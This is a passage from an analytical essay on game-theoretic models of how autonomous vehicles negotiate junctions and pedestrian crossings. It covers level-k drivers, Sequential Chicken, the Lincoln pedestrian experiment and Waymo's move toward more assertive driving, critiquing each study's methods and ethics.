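A level-1 driver that meets a level-2 driver mistakes it for a level-0 driver. The mistake does no harm, because level-0 and level-2 drivers behave alike in many situations. When two level-1 drivers meet, each expects the other to yield less than it does, while two level-2 drivers each expect the other to yield more than it does.

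Tian and colleagues staged encounters among three cars at a four-way junction, a T-junction and a roundabout. Three level-2 cars collided in all three layouts, and three level-1 cars got stuck at the T-junction. When a level-2 car met two level-1 cars, all three got through. The researchers had chosen starting positions to produce these results, so they also ran 2,000 episodes with random starts to measure how often a car got through without a collision or a deadlock. They report the success rates only in plots, which show that level-2 cars among other level-2 cars did worst, success fell as the number of cars rose, and roundabouts were the safest layout.

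Suppose drivers in real traffic had fixed levels, with a share q at level-2 and the rest at level-1, and met in pairs at random. A level-1 driver would meet a level-2 driver in 2q(1 − q) of encounters, which is never more than half. In the other encounters, at least half of the total, both drivers would have the same level and misjudge each other. Not every such encounter would end badly, because one car often arrives first. But real drivers crash or get stuck far less often than that, and one likely reason is that they share rules about who goes first, which the level-k drivers lack.

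Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, built a different model that includes right-of-way rules. In each pair of cars, the one closer to the junction leads. If they are equally close, the car on the right leads, and failing that, a car going straight leads one that is turning. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each combination of junction and number of cars. With two or four cars at three-way and four-way junctions, they saw no collisions or deadlocks, although 100 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%. With six cars at a four-way junction, 3% of runs failed, compared with almost half under an earlier scheme in which cars chose only between stopping and going. In the hardest case, ten cars at a five-way junction, 84% of runs succeeded.

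Most of the remaining collisions began as deadlocks. When every car had stopped, the model let each one creep forward at random to see whether it could go first, and sometimes two did so at once. The rules had left drivers with little need to guess about each other, and the crashes happened largely in situations the rules didn't cover.

### Estimating the other driver's level

An AV could avoid both kinds of mismatch if it could tell which sort of driver it had met. Tian, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, designed a controller that tries to do this. It keeps a number P, its belief that the other driver is aggressive (level-2), and updates it after each move:

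P(t+1) = (1 − b)P(t) + b if the move looked aggressive,

P(t+1) = (1 − b)P(t) if it looked cautious.

The step size b sets how quickly the belief changes. The controller classifies each move by checking whether it is closer to what a level-1 or a level-2 driver would have done in the same position. If both would have done the same thing, P does not change. The controller plans as if the other driver were level-1 when P is below 0.5, and level-2 otherwise.

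Suppose the AV starts with P = 0.1 and b is 0.2. One aggressive move raises P to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28, a second raises it to 0.424, and a third to 0.539. The AV starts treating the other driver as aggressive only after the third move.

In the roundabout study b was 0.6, which makes the controller switch plans much more readily. P is at least 0.6 after an aggressive move and at most 0.4 after a cautious one, whatever it was before. The controller's plan therefore depends only on the last move that told the two types apart. This happens with any b above 0.5, even though the formula is meant to take past behaviour into account.

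Tian and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the controller met one simulated driver of either type, and both cars got through in 93.4% of them. Seven people then drove the other car by keyboard, ten times each, and both cars got through in 62 of the 70 runs (88.6%). The paper doesn't break down the failures, which included collisions, deadlocks, leaving the road and crossing into oncoming lanes. The researchers note that the people may have driven more boldly than they would on a real road. The gap between the two rates is weak evidence that people are harder for the controller to judge than simulated drivers. If the true failure rate with people were also 6.6%, eight or more failures in 70 runs would still occur about one time in eleven.

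In one of these runs, the human driver accelerated toward the roundabout, and the AV slowed down because it estimated that the driver was aggressive. The driver then realised that the cars were too close and braked, so the AV revised its estimate and went first. An AV with a fixed estimate could not have responded to the driver's change of mind.

The cut-off at 0.5 remains a problem because when P is 0.49, the controller plans as if there were no chance that the other driver is aggressive. With the weights in the 2019 network model, a car crossing at top speed scores about 56 points more over one second than a car standing still. A collision in the last of the four steps subtracts about 563 points, including the separation penalty. Under these rewards, going is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below about one in ten, so the controller should be about 90% sure that the other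 driver is cautious before it goes. Because it goes when it is only 51% sure, it is overconfident by design, however accurate its estimates are.

Li and colleagues describe a version that avoids this. It calculates the reward against each possible level and weights the results by the probability it assigns to each, so a 49% chance of meeting an aggressive driver gets a weight of 49%. But the estimate can still go wrong. In one of their simulations, a car with this controller saw a second car wait for a third. The second car was waiting because the priority rules required it to, but the controller took this as a sign of a general willingness to yield and pulled out in front, although the second car had priority over the first. The second car gave way, so nothing that followed would have corrected the mistake.

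### Does a junction leave enough time?

Three moves take three-quarters of a second. At 5 metres a second, a car travels 3.75 metres in that time and needs another 2.5 metres to stop with hard braking, so the delay looks acceptable. At 30 mph, with the same delay and braking, the car would travel about 28 metres in total before stopping.

The more serious difficulty is that useful evidence arrives late. Both types of driver plan only one second ahead, and they differ only in what they predict other cars will do. Until some plan would bring two cars' separation boxes together within that second, both types choose the same move and P doesn't change. A car at top speed needs a full second to stop, so if the AV takes three-quarters of a second to learn that the other driver is aggressive, it may have too little time left to react. With b at 0.6 it needs only a quarter of a second, but then a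 single misleading move can change which type it judges the other driver to be.

Real drivers often give earlier evidence, such as slowing down well before a junction. This controller would ignore it, because neither of its two models slows down at that distance. A longer planning horizon would help, but the number of sequences to compare grows sixfold with every extra step.

Tian and colleagues' 2019 study used a slower form of the update. It raises the belief in the level that best matched the last move, leaves the other unchanged, and then rescales both to sum to one. With b at 0.6, P goes from 0.1 to 0.42, then to 0.57, so the controller needs two aggressive moves. With b at 0.2, it would need five.

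They tested this controller on a model of some Los Angeles streets with a four-way junction, a roundabout and two T-junctions. Each test had 2,000 runs, and a run counted as a deadlock if the AV did not get through within 300 seconds. Collisions and deadlocks both rose with the number of other cars, and both were most common when all the other cars were level-2. But the type of traffic affected the adaptive controller less than it affected drivers with a fixed level.

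In one failure, the AV and a level-1 car at a roundabout each waited for the other until the run was effectively lost. The researchers suggest that a larger b might have helped the AV identify the other driver sooner. That seems unlikely to be the whole answer, because two informative moves are always enough to change the estimate when b is 0.6. The stationary cars may have made few moves that distinguished a cautious driver from an aggressive one. Creeping forward, as in the model by Li and colleagues, would at least make the other driver react.

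### A simpler controller that does not guess

Tian and colleagues also tested a controller with no beliefs about levels. If another car's path crosses its own and that car is within a set distance, the controller tries to stay as far away as possible. Otherwise it speeds up. With the distance set at 14 metres, it did worse than the adaptive controller. In heavy traffic its collision rate eventually fell, but only because it yielded so constantly that it often failed to get through the junction.

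They then varied the distance with 15 other cars on the road, running 2,000 simulations for each setting:

| Distance at which the AV yields | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 m | Good among level-1 cars, poor in other traffic |
| 7.5 to 11 m | Worst in all three kinds of traffic |
| 11.5 to 13 m | Good in all three |
| Above 13 m | Many deadlocks |

Setting the car's boldness halfway between the extremes was worse than making it either bold or fairly cautious. Tian and colleagues explain that such a car can collide with both aggressive and cautious drivers. In a separate run with the simple controller, the AV stopped inside a roundabout for a car some way off to its right. A level-2 car on its left expected it to keep going, did not slow down, and hit it. The AV's caution caused the crash because the level-2 driver had overestimated its assertiveness.

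The recommended range of 11.5 to 13 metres depends on how the researchers scored the results. They gave a collision 10 penalty points and a deadlock 5, so one collision counted only as much as two deadlocks. With a more realistic penalty for collisions, the best distance would probably be longer, and an engineer would have to accept more deadlocks.

### How well the models fit recorded traffic

Tian and colleagues compared their simulated drivers with 56 recorded scenarios at a T-junction. As the number of cars increased, average speeds changed in similar ways in the simulations and the recordings, although the simulated cars were slower, partly because of the speed cap. They also closely reproduced two of the recorded encounters using one level-2 car and one or two level-1 cars. In both encounters, the drivers' beliefs fit. It is hard to tell from average speeds who expected whom to yield,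 so this is only a weak test of the theory.

Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, used far more data, from 2,168 drivers on the US-101 highway and 1,835 on Interstate 80. They trained level-1, level-2 and level-3 drivers by trial and error on a simulated highway. For each real driver, they ran a statistical test on every situation the driver had met several times, and counted the situation as a match if the test couldn't distinguish the driver's choices from the model's. For comparison, they applied the same test to a model that chose its moves at random.

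| Road | Fewest observations per situation | Level-k model matches | Random driver matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 | 3 | 77% | 34% |
| US-101 | 5 | 73% | 21% |
| I-80 | 3 | 72% | 15% |
| I-80 | 5 | 64% | 6% |

The random driver's 34% shows how easy the test is to pass with only three observations. Requiring five observations lowers every figure, so some of the matches came from a shortage of data. The level-k model still does far better than chance, and its lead grows under the stricter test. A version that sorted distances and speeds into a few broad categories matched only 35% to 46% of situations, so fitting real drivers took precise information about nearby cars as well as the right theory of how people reason. But highway drivers mostly keep their distance and change lanes, and a model can predict that well without correctly predicting who will yield at a junction.

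The best evidence on junctions comes from Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki's *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021). They counted how often each model allowed for what drivers did in 1,678 encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles, recorded in Canada and Germany. Their own level-0 driver is either accommodating, and waits unless no way of waiting is safe enough for it, or non-accommodating, and goes unless no way of going is safe enough.

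| Model | Canada, left turns | Canada, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating level-0 | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Level-1, expecting either form of level-0 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Earlier level-k model, better of two settings | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

The simplest model, in which a driver doesn't predict other drivers' choices at all, fits best. Sarkar and colleagues are not surprised that the model of an accommodating driver does well, since most turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic. The rules also require this, so the recordings can't show whether these drivers were cautious by nature or just obeying the law.

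The comparison with the earlier level-k model is less clear than it looks because the models were scored differently. The earlier model got credit only when it gave the observed behaviour a probability of at least one half. The others got credit if the behaviour was among those they allowed for some level of concern about safety, which the researchers could choose afterwards. Left turns in Canada were harder to match than right turns because impatient drivers crept forward, which didn't fit any steady level of concern. A creeping car had also misled Zoox's software in its Las Vegas crash.

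### Everything depends on level 0

The main objection to level-k models is that the level-0 rule determines how drivers at every higher level behave. Sarkar and colleagues raise this objection, and doubt that human drivers would limit themselves to rules as crude as the usual level-0 ones. Changing the level-0 rule can reverse which drivers go and which wait. For example, if level-0 drivers at a junction always waited, level-1 drivers would go and level-2 drivers would wait.

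*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier highway model in which a careful level-0 driver brakes for cars ahead and never changes lanes. Level-1 drivers do change lanes, so in one simulation a level-2 driver with a clear lane ahead held back in case a neighbour moved across. A level-1 driver would have accelerated, so the level-2 driver can be the more cautious one in this model. In 10,000 runs for each number of cars, level-2 drivers among level-1 traffic also had more dangerously close encounters than level-1 drivers among level-0 traffic. Li and colleagues suggest that level-1 traffic is harder to predict.

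The objection also weakens the case for filling the simulated junctions with level-1 and level-2 drivers. Tian and colleagues chose those levels because they were the most common among people in laboratory experiments. But level 0 picks at random in the number-guessing game described earlier, whereas a level-0 driver treats other cars as parked, so finding many level-1 players doesn't show that many drivers are level-1. We therefore can't infer from the experiments what share of drivers are cautious, and the even mix of the two types in some of the simulations is an assumption. Engineers can use such traffic to compare two controllers, but not to estimate how often either would crash on a real road.

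One reply is to make level 0 more realistic, as Sarkar and colleagues did with their two forms, which together account for every encounter in their data. They regard this as a strength, but it is also a reason for doubt, because a model that can explain both waiting and going after the fact may not predict either. They do not explain what makes a driver switch from one form to the other, and accept that this makes their level-0 model partly descriptive. Forecasting at a junction requires knowing what triggers the switch, because the danger comes when a patient driver loses patience.

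Another reply is to let the estimated level change during the encounter, as the adaptive controllers do. If the estimate follows the driver's behaviour closely enough, it matters less whether "level-2" accurately describes how the driver thinks, because the controller uses the label only to predict that the driver will probably push on. This works best when only one side is adapting. Two cars with the same controller, arriving together, could both brake, both estimate that the other is cautious, both set off, and both brake again.

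The third reply is to plan for several driver models instead of looking for the right one. Sarkar and colleagues' robust planner starts with a list of driver types, including both forms of level 0, level-1 drivers and two kinds that reason in a more conventional game-theoretic way. It rules out any type that could not have behaved as the other driver has so far. It then works out how well each of its possible moves could turn out against each remaining type, and chooses the move with the best result against the least favourable type. This is less cautious than preparing for the worst thing that any driver could physically do. It still relies on the list including the other driver's real type, and on people behaving as their type predicts.

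They tested the planner in simulations of three situations that often lead to crashes. When a car was pulling out of a parking space or merging just before a junction, the robust planner and their level-1 model succeeded more often than the alternatives, and how much the drivers cared about safety made little difference. In the third situation, a car waiting to turn left was already in the junction when the light turned yellow, and two oncoming cars might speed up to get through. Here every model's results depended heavily on the drivers, and the models succeeded mainly when the turning driver was willing to accept more risk. Drivers who wanted a wide safety margin tended to get stuck in the middle of the junction.

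## Pedestrians playing chicken with a self-driving vehicle

Some of the simulated drivers got stuck in a junction because they required a wide safety margin. Robots that move among pedestrians can get stuck similarly. In the freezing robot problem, a robot makes little or no progress because it treats every nearby person as a reason to stop. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, trace the name to Trautman and Krause's *Unfreezing the robot* (2010), which dealt with dense crowds. A robot that predicts each person's path separately may calculate that every route is blocked because it underestimates how much people would yield to it.

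Camara and Fox are more concerned with a vehicle that correctly predicts that nobody will yield to it, because its own behaviour has led people not to. If a vehicle always stops for pedestrians, they learn that they can walk out in front of it, and on a busy street it may never get through.

People adjust quickly to what they know about local drivers. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly while tourists hesitate and then dash. Pedestrians can never be sure that a human driver will stop. But Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a self-driving car won't be drunk or distracted, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has room to brake.

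Michieli and Badia modelled a cyclist who always rides out in front of an AV but, under the payoffs they invented, yields to a human driver about 94% of the time. Simulated collisions became rarer as the share of AVs rose, so the cyclists' boldness delayed the AVs rather than causing more collisions.

### Chicken in small steps

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) proposed a model called Sequential Chicken, which replaces the single choice in Chicken with a series of small ones. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point at right angles, each along a line of boxes. On every turn, both simultaneously choose either SLOW, which moves them one box, or FAST, which moves them two. Neither can swerve, signal or stop completely.

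In Soni and Fox's version, a crash happens when both players are in the last two boxes of their lines, numbered 1 and 0. There are two crash boxes because a player moving FAST could jump over a single one. As in the one-step game, all losses are measured in seconds.

To solve the game, one starts at the end and works backward. If V(y, x) is the value of the state in which the vehicle is y boxes away and the pedestrian is x boxes away, then

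V(y, x) = equilibrium value of the game with outcomes V(y−1, x−1), V(y−1, x−2), V(y−2, x−1) and V(y−2, x−2).

The four outcomes correspond to the four combinations of SLOW and FAST. A player's value is the result they can expect if both players follow the equilibrium from that point on.

For example, suppose that a turn lasts one second and a crash costs 3 seconds. A SLOW move leaves a player one box behind, which is half a second at full speed. When both players are two boxes away, every combination of moves takes them into the crash boxes, so their last real choice comes at three boxes. The pedestrian's costs there, in seconds, are:

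| | Vehicle goes SLOW | Vehicle goes FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes SLOW | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian goes FAST | 0 | 3 |

The top left figure is high because two SLOW moves bring both players to two boxes, where they can no longer avoid a crash. Let q be the probability that the vehicle goes SLOW. On average, the pedestrian loses 3(1 − q) seconds by going FAST and 0.5 + 3q seconds by going SLOW. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, these losses are equal, which gives q = 0.42. The game is symmetric, so the pedestrian also goes SLOW with probability 0.42, and each player expects to lose 1.75 seconds.

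That figure is used in the decision one box earlier. At four boxes, two FAST moves make a crash certain, for a loss of 3. With two SLOW moves, each side loses half a second and they reach the state just solved, for a total loss of 0.5 + 1.75 = 2.25 each. If only the pedestrian goes SLOW, they must go SLOW again on the next turn to stay clear of the vehicle, and they lose one second in all. The expected loss is 3(1 − q) for FAST and 2.25q + (1 − q) for SLOW, and the two are equal when q is 0.47.

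If a crash is as bad as losing C seconds, a player yields at the last decision with probability 1/2 − 1/(4C), which gets close to one half as C grows. Soni and Fox describe the probability of yielding as rising toward one half as the players approach each other. Once one player yields and the other doesn't, the contest ends and the player in front goes first.

The solution always leaves some chance that neither player yields. If the vehicle were certain to yield, the pedestrian would always go FAST and the vehicle would freeze. If the vehicle were certain to go, pedestrians would have to give way, but a determined pedestrian could make the same commitment, and a symmetric game gives neither player priority. Each player instead chooses at random, with probabilities set so that the other gains nothing by always going FAST.

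Fox and colleagues derived this result for players who reveal their intentions only through their positions. They suggest that other kinds of signalling could make collisions less likely. A priority rule that both sides followed could also reduce the risk.

### The Lincoln experiment

Soni and Fox tested the model at the University of Lincoln with OpenPodcar2, a small self-driving vehicle that carries one person. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of it. The vehicle never exceeded 0.2 metres a second. To slow the pedestrians by a similar factor, the researchers told them to put one foot on every floor tile, which cut their walking speed to less than a third of normal. Each pedestrian started 6 to 8 metres from the crossing point, and the vehicle at first started 4.3 metres away.

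Every half second, the controller calculated when the vehicle and the pedestrian would each reach the crossing point at full speed. If one would be clear before the other arrived, the vehicle drove on. Otherwise the controller looked up the solution for the current state and chose SLOW or FAST at random, using that solution's probabilities. It kept no record of earlier moves, so it couldn't adapt to a pedestrian who pushed ahead every time.

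Ordinary robot software would have stopped for the pedestrian and ended the game. The researchers therefore removed pedestrians from the images that the vehicle used to find obstacles. For safety, they relied on an operator on board, who had to hold down a switch to keep the motors running. They told the pedestrians that if the operator had to step in, the pedestrian would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

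The recordings contained 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflict states, where the pedestrian and the vehicle would have reached the crossing point at about the same time. The pedestrian eventually won 57% of these and the vehicle 43%. But to produce as many close contests as possible, the operator moved the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost. This pushes the results toward an even split, so the 57% is weak evidence of who would win on a real street.

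The timing of yielding is more informative. In 26% of the conflict states, the pedestrian immediately went SLOW. Almost nobody had yielded at 4 metres from the crossing point, but if the vehicle kept going, nearly everybody yielded before reaching that point. The model matched this pattern best with a crash penalty of 3 seconds. It failed in the last metre, where it predicts roughly even odds of yielding but nearly all the pedestrians yielded. Soni and Fox consider this unimportant in practice because people seldom got that close without yielding.

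### What the vehicle expected of the pedestrians

The vehicle played as if both sides considered a crash as bad as losing 100 seconds. It did not forecast the pedestrian's behavior separately, but its solution implied a forecast by assuming that the pedestrian had the same preferences and strategy as the vehicle. A pedestrian who considers a crash only as bad as losing 3 seconds yields less than that forecast predicts.

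The worked example shows how much less. A player who starts eight boxes away and keeps going FAST makes decisions at eight, six and four boxes, and after that it is too late to yield. Extending the calculation back to eight boxes gives these probabilities of yielding at each decision, as long as the other player has kept going too:

| | Crash costs 3 seconds | Crash costs 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
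| Yields at 8 boxes | 11% | 58% |
| Yields at 6 boxes | 27% | 61% |
| Yields at 4 boxes | 47% | 66% |
| Never yields | 34% | 6% |

The figures in the right-hand column can exceed one half because two players who both yield get another chance to settle who goes first, while two who both push on have less space left to do so.

If the vehicle kept going from eight boxes, it would overestimate the pedestrian's willingness to yield, predicting that the pedestrian would hold out 6% of the time when the true figure was 34%. By its own valuation, it would lose about 34 seconds by holding its course, rather than the predicted 6, whereas giving way usually loses a second or less. The mistake did no damage at 0.2 metres a second, but in a car at normal speed it would resemble Google's forecast about the bus.

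The vehicle also yielded often, and a pedestrian who understood its strategy could have exploited that. Against the 100-second strategy, a pedestrian who considered a crash as bad as losing 100 seconds would do equally well by pushing ahead or yielding. Anyone who considered a crash less bad than that would do best never to yield. For example, a pedestrian who considered a crash as bad as losing 3 seconds and always went FAST from eight boxes away would have a 6% chance of crashing, for an average loss of about 0.2 seconds, but would lose at least half a second by yielding even once.

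Yet the vehicle won 43% of the conflicts. So either many pedestrians cared more about the vehicle than 3 seconds suggests, or they didn't realise how readily it would give way. Soni and Fox report combined results for the 20 crossings, so we can't tell whether people grew bolder with practice.

### Earlier estimates of the crash cost

The researchers set the vehicle's crash penalty at 100 seconds on the basis of previous studies, but most of the studies that fitted the model to people had found a much lower penalty. The first, *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), describes eight pairs of players who pushed pieces along a board, showing cards marked 1 or 2 to choose their speed. In some games, the first player across won two chocolates and the second won one, while a collision left both with nothing. The best fit for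 these games put the crash penalty at about zero. The prizes partly explain this, since a player who crashed instead of yielding lost only one chocolate. A player deciding once between certain second place and going ahead should go whenever the other is more likely than not to yield.

Nine pairs of volunteers at Lincoln walked toward each other on a floor marked with squares, again choosing speeds with cards. *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues) found that they disliked a crash as much as losing two-thirds of a turn, with each turn lasting about two seconds. In a later study, *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020), pairs walked naturally, and their movement was then divided into turns of 0.09 seconds. The tracking equipment recorded only 14 of the games well enough to use, and in the fitted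 model a crash was as bad as losing half a turn. In both walking studies, the best fit treated about 11% of moves as random.

Virtual reality let researchers simulate a full-sized car and a convincing collision. *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and Merat, 2019) reported that people valued avoiding a collision about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds.

| Experiment | Counterpart | Fitted crash cost in seconds |
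|---|---|---|
| Board game with chocolates | Person | About 0 |
| Walking in turns | Person | About 1.3 |
| Walking naturally | Person | About 0.05 |
| Virtual reality | Simulated self-driving car | About 0.16 |
| Lincoln, 2026 | Real self-driving vehicle | 3 |

Nobody considers a collision only as bad as a delay of a twentieth of a second. The estimates for the two walking studies differ by a factor of nearly 30 in seconds but are close in turns, at two-thirds of a turn and half a turn. This suggests that the result depends heavily on how long the researchers make each turn. The model compares how bad a crash is with the time lost by one SLOW move, which is almost nothing if turns are very short. In the worked example, a player never has a reason to yield if a crash is only as bad as losing half a turn, because yielding loses at least that much time. But people in the study of natural walking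 did yield, and sometimes both tried to yield at once.

The box size is also unclear in the 2026 experiment. Soni and Fox give the pedestrian's box as 0.2 metres in one place and 0.5 metres in another, and a turn would last longer with the larger box. Correcting this might change the estimate of 3 seconds by a factor of two or three, but it would still be far below 100 seconds.

In their review of the earlier work, Camara and Fox report that people walking in the laboratory valued avoiding a crash at around 3 seconds of delay, while people in virtual reality valued it at a nearly infinite time. They conclude that virtual reality is much closer to real life. The first virtual-reality study estimated 0.16 seconds, which doesn't support that conclusion. The review may rely on later virtual-reality experiments, but the conflict makes it hard to say whether a more realistic setting raises the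 estimate.

### Why the cost came out so low

The most obvious explanation, which Soni and Fox favour in their conclusion, is that the pedestrians were in no danger. The vehicle was slower than a crawling baby, and the pedestrians knew that an operator could stop it. The only penalty was a failed crossing, and how much that mattered depended on whether they expected to have to repeat it. Each crossing took one to two minutes, so anyone who expected a repeat should have treated a failure as a loss of 60 to 120 seconds, which is close to the vehicle's assumption. The instructions didn't mention repeats, and the low estimate suggests that few people expected them.

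Three people forced the operator to make an emergency stop. Afterwards, all three said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three crossings out of 540 can't account for the overall result, but they are direct evidence that some people were bold because they correctly believed the operator would stop the vehicle. Others may have relied on the operator without acting aggressively enough to need an emergency stop.

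The second explanation is that the pedestrians were avoiding discomfort rather than injury. The model's crash boxes cover near misses as well as contact, so the fitted crash penalty may reflect discomfort at having a machine come too close. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones, including an intimate zone up to 0.45 metres away and a personal zone from 0.45 to 1.2 metres. Soni and Fox suggest that people who got very close to the vehicle may have frozen in discomfort, which would fit with nearly everyone yielding in the last metre.

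This explanation also accounts for the low penalty estimated in the walking studies, since brushing past another person is mildly awkward. But a lack of danger would produce the same result, and no experiment so far separates the two. An experiment could do so by keeping the distances the same and varying only how dangerous the vehicle seemed. If discomfort is what matters, the estimate should barely change. Soni and Fox propose a related improvement to the model, with separate penalties for contact and for different degrees of closeness.

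The third possibility is that the fitted crash cost reflects what pedestrians believed about the vehicle, rather than how much they minded a crash. To fit that cost, the researchers assumed that both players had the same costs, knew it, and played the equilibrium. Soni and Fox acknowledge that the vehicle violated the first assumption. A pedestrian who considers a crash as bad as a 50-second delay, but is 99% sure that the vehicle will give way, expects to lose only half a second by pressing on, and so would behave like someone who doesn't much mind a crash. The instructions had said that the vehicle would change speed either to let participants pass or to pass in front of them, and participants could reasonably have guessed that a university's robot would give way. Asking them how likely they thought this was, as Manski recommends, would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

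The reason for the pedestrians' boldness affects how they will behave when such vehicles reach the street. If they were bold because the vehicle was harmless, they will be more careful near a fast one, but if they expected it to stop, they will stay bold near any vehicle known for stopping, however heavy it is.

A collision harms a pedestrian far more than a car, and accounts differ on how this affects yielding. Camara and Fox report that the weaker player yields more often, whereas Soni and Fox write that the car yields less often and the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same. In the worked example, raising the pedestrian's crash penalty makes the vehicle yield slightly more, because each player chooses probabilities that make the other indifferent. The disagreement probably comes from different ways of choosing among equilibria. An engineer would have to settle it before using this model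 to forecast pedestrians' behaviour, because it determines whether the forecast should change when the vehicle gets heavier.

### Should a car threaten pedestrians?

Under the original model, a vehicle should sometimes keep going when it could still yield, even though the pedestrian may also keep going. Camara and Fox call this undesirable and unethical as a real solution. They add that if a car killed somebody because programmers had deliberately built in that risk, a court might treat the death as premeditated murder instead of an accident. They also find almost no precedent for civilian engineers deliberately designing a system to harm members of the public, even to benefit others.

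If both sides give a realistic weight to avoiding a crash, the risk in each encounter is small but not zero. In the worked example, if both consider a crash as bad as losing a million seconds and start far apart on the grid, the probability of a collision is a few in ten million. A fleet that had a million such encounters a day would hit somebody every few days. If both sides considered a crash ten times as bad, there would be roughly a tenth as many collisions, but each would count for ten times as much. Human drivers also take risks with pedestrians, though few would say they had chosen how often to hit one.

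Camara and Fox reply that the threat doesn't have to be a collision. The equations work just as well with a milder penalty, provided the vehicle imposes it more often. They mention horns and water jets, but favour driving close enough to make a pushy pedestrian uncomfortable. In the worked example, two players who start eight boxes from the crossing point both end up in the crash boxes 5% of the time when the penalty is equivalent to losing 100 seconds, and 18% of the time when it is equivalent to losing 3. The 18% rate may be tolerable if the penalty is only a moment's unease.

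The reply is most convincing for slow vehicles. A vehicle that enters someone's personal space from straight ahead can stop in time only if its stopping distance is less than 1.2 metres. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can't be going faster than about 1.9 metres per second, or 4 mph. At 30 mph it needs nearly 20 metres to stop. A delivery robot on a pavement could use this kind of pressure safely, but a car in ordinary traffic that got as close would risk a collision. People find fast cars alarming from much further away, so a car might exert pressure from a safe distance. Researchers would have to measure that effect separately, since the Lincoln results come from a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second.

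The pressure may also not last. Camara and Fox define a trust zone, in which the car can still brake but the pedestrian can no longer get out of its way, so the pedestrian depends entirely on the car's decision. Driving at people in that zone frightens them if they doubt that the car will brake, but the doubt should fade once they learn that it always does. The method would then work only if people still felt uncomfortable when they knew they were safe.

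Milder penalties still fall on people who never agreed to them. The model doesn't distinguish between pedestrians, so the vehicle would treat a child or someone who hasn't seen it the same way as someone exploiting it. According to Camara and Fox, the legal status of even small deliberate penalties is unclear, and the Law Commission considered the Sequential Chicken model in its work on updating British law for AVs.

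Michieli and Badia suggest leaving the penalty to the law. In a modified version of their game, cars have priority and cyclists are always fined for crossing in front of them. The only equilibrium is then for the cyclist to yield and the AV to go. The fine makes yielding the better choice even if the cyclist knows that the car would stop, so the car never has to threaten anyone. But the fine has to be certain, so somebody has to identify the people who cross. Camara and Fox cite reports that Shenzhen has tried this with face recognition, and warn that such systems would run into data protection law in Europe.

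## Waymo's more assertive driving and people who test yielding machines

Years before the Lincoln experiment, Waymo had trouble with vehicles that yielded too readily. The Truth About Cars' *Work in Progress* (2018) describes a Waymo van whose repeated, tentative attempts to change lanes seemed to confuse the drivers around it. A passenger complained that his van sometimes missed its motorway exit because it was too cautious. Waymo had already spent months trying to make the vans more "assertive". It was still trying in 2025, when it had enough cars on the road to hold up a city's traffic.

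### From waiting politely to "confidently assertive"

Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, told Bindley (2025) in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said the change was necessary for growth on San Francisco's busy streets and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

Waymo's older cars would wait if they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. One regular passenger stopped taking them downtown after hers sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. By late 2025, she found that they handled downtown as well as a human driver and would steer around double-parked cars. At a four-way stop with several lanes, one Waymo set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. Another startled a pedestrian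 by accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front end.

The change didn't happen all at once. SFist's *It's not your imagination* (2025) had already reported the same kind of rolling start at a crosswalk in June. The older cars also hadn't been timid with everybody, so a fleet can apparently defer too much to cars and too little to pedestrians. Ionescu's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024) summarises the experience of a journalist who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk.

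Several of the incidents in Bindley's article concern traffic rules rather than who gives way. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and nothing in the account suggests it pushed in front of anyone. Ludwick's own example is a car that crosses a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, where the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic. That manoeuvre is assertive only if someone is coming the other way. The rolling start at the crosswalk is both assertive and, according to SFist, technically illegal.

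Waymo has not published what it changed in the software. It may have raised its forecasts of how often others yield, or given more weight to delay. Ludwick's remark about disruption suggests the latter, since a hesitating car also holds up everyone behind it. In the junction game from the first section, a car that waited lost 3 seconds, or 5 if both cars stopped, and a crash counted as losing 100. If the planner also counts the time lost by two cars queuing behind, those delays triple, and the car goes when it is 86% sure the other will yield instead of 95%, even though its forecast is the same. With a more realistic penalty for crashes, tripling the delays would still roughly triple the chance of being wrong that the planner accepts.

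David Margines, another Waymo product director, gave a different reason, saying that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because other people expect human habits. That is plausible in the long run, but during the change, people who have learned that Waymos always wait will expect them to yield more than they do, as the startled pedestrian did. These people have to learn the new style one encounter at a time, even though Waymo can update a whole fleet within days.

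### Standoffs and stalls

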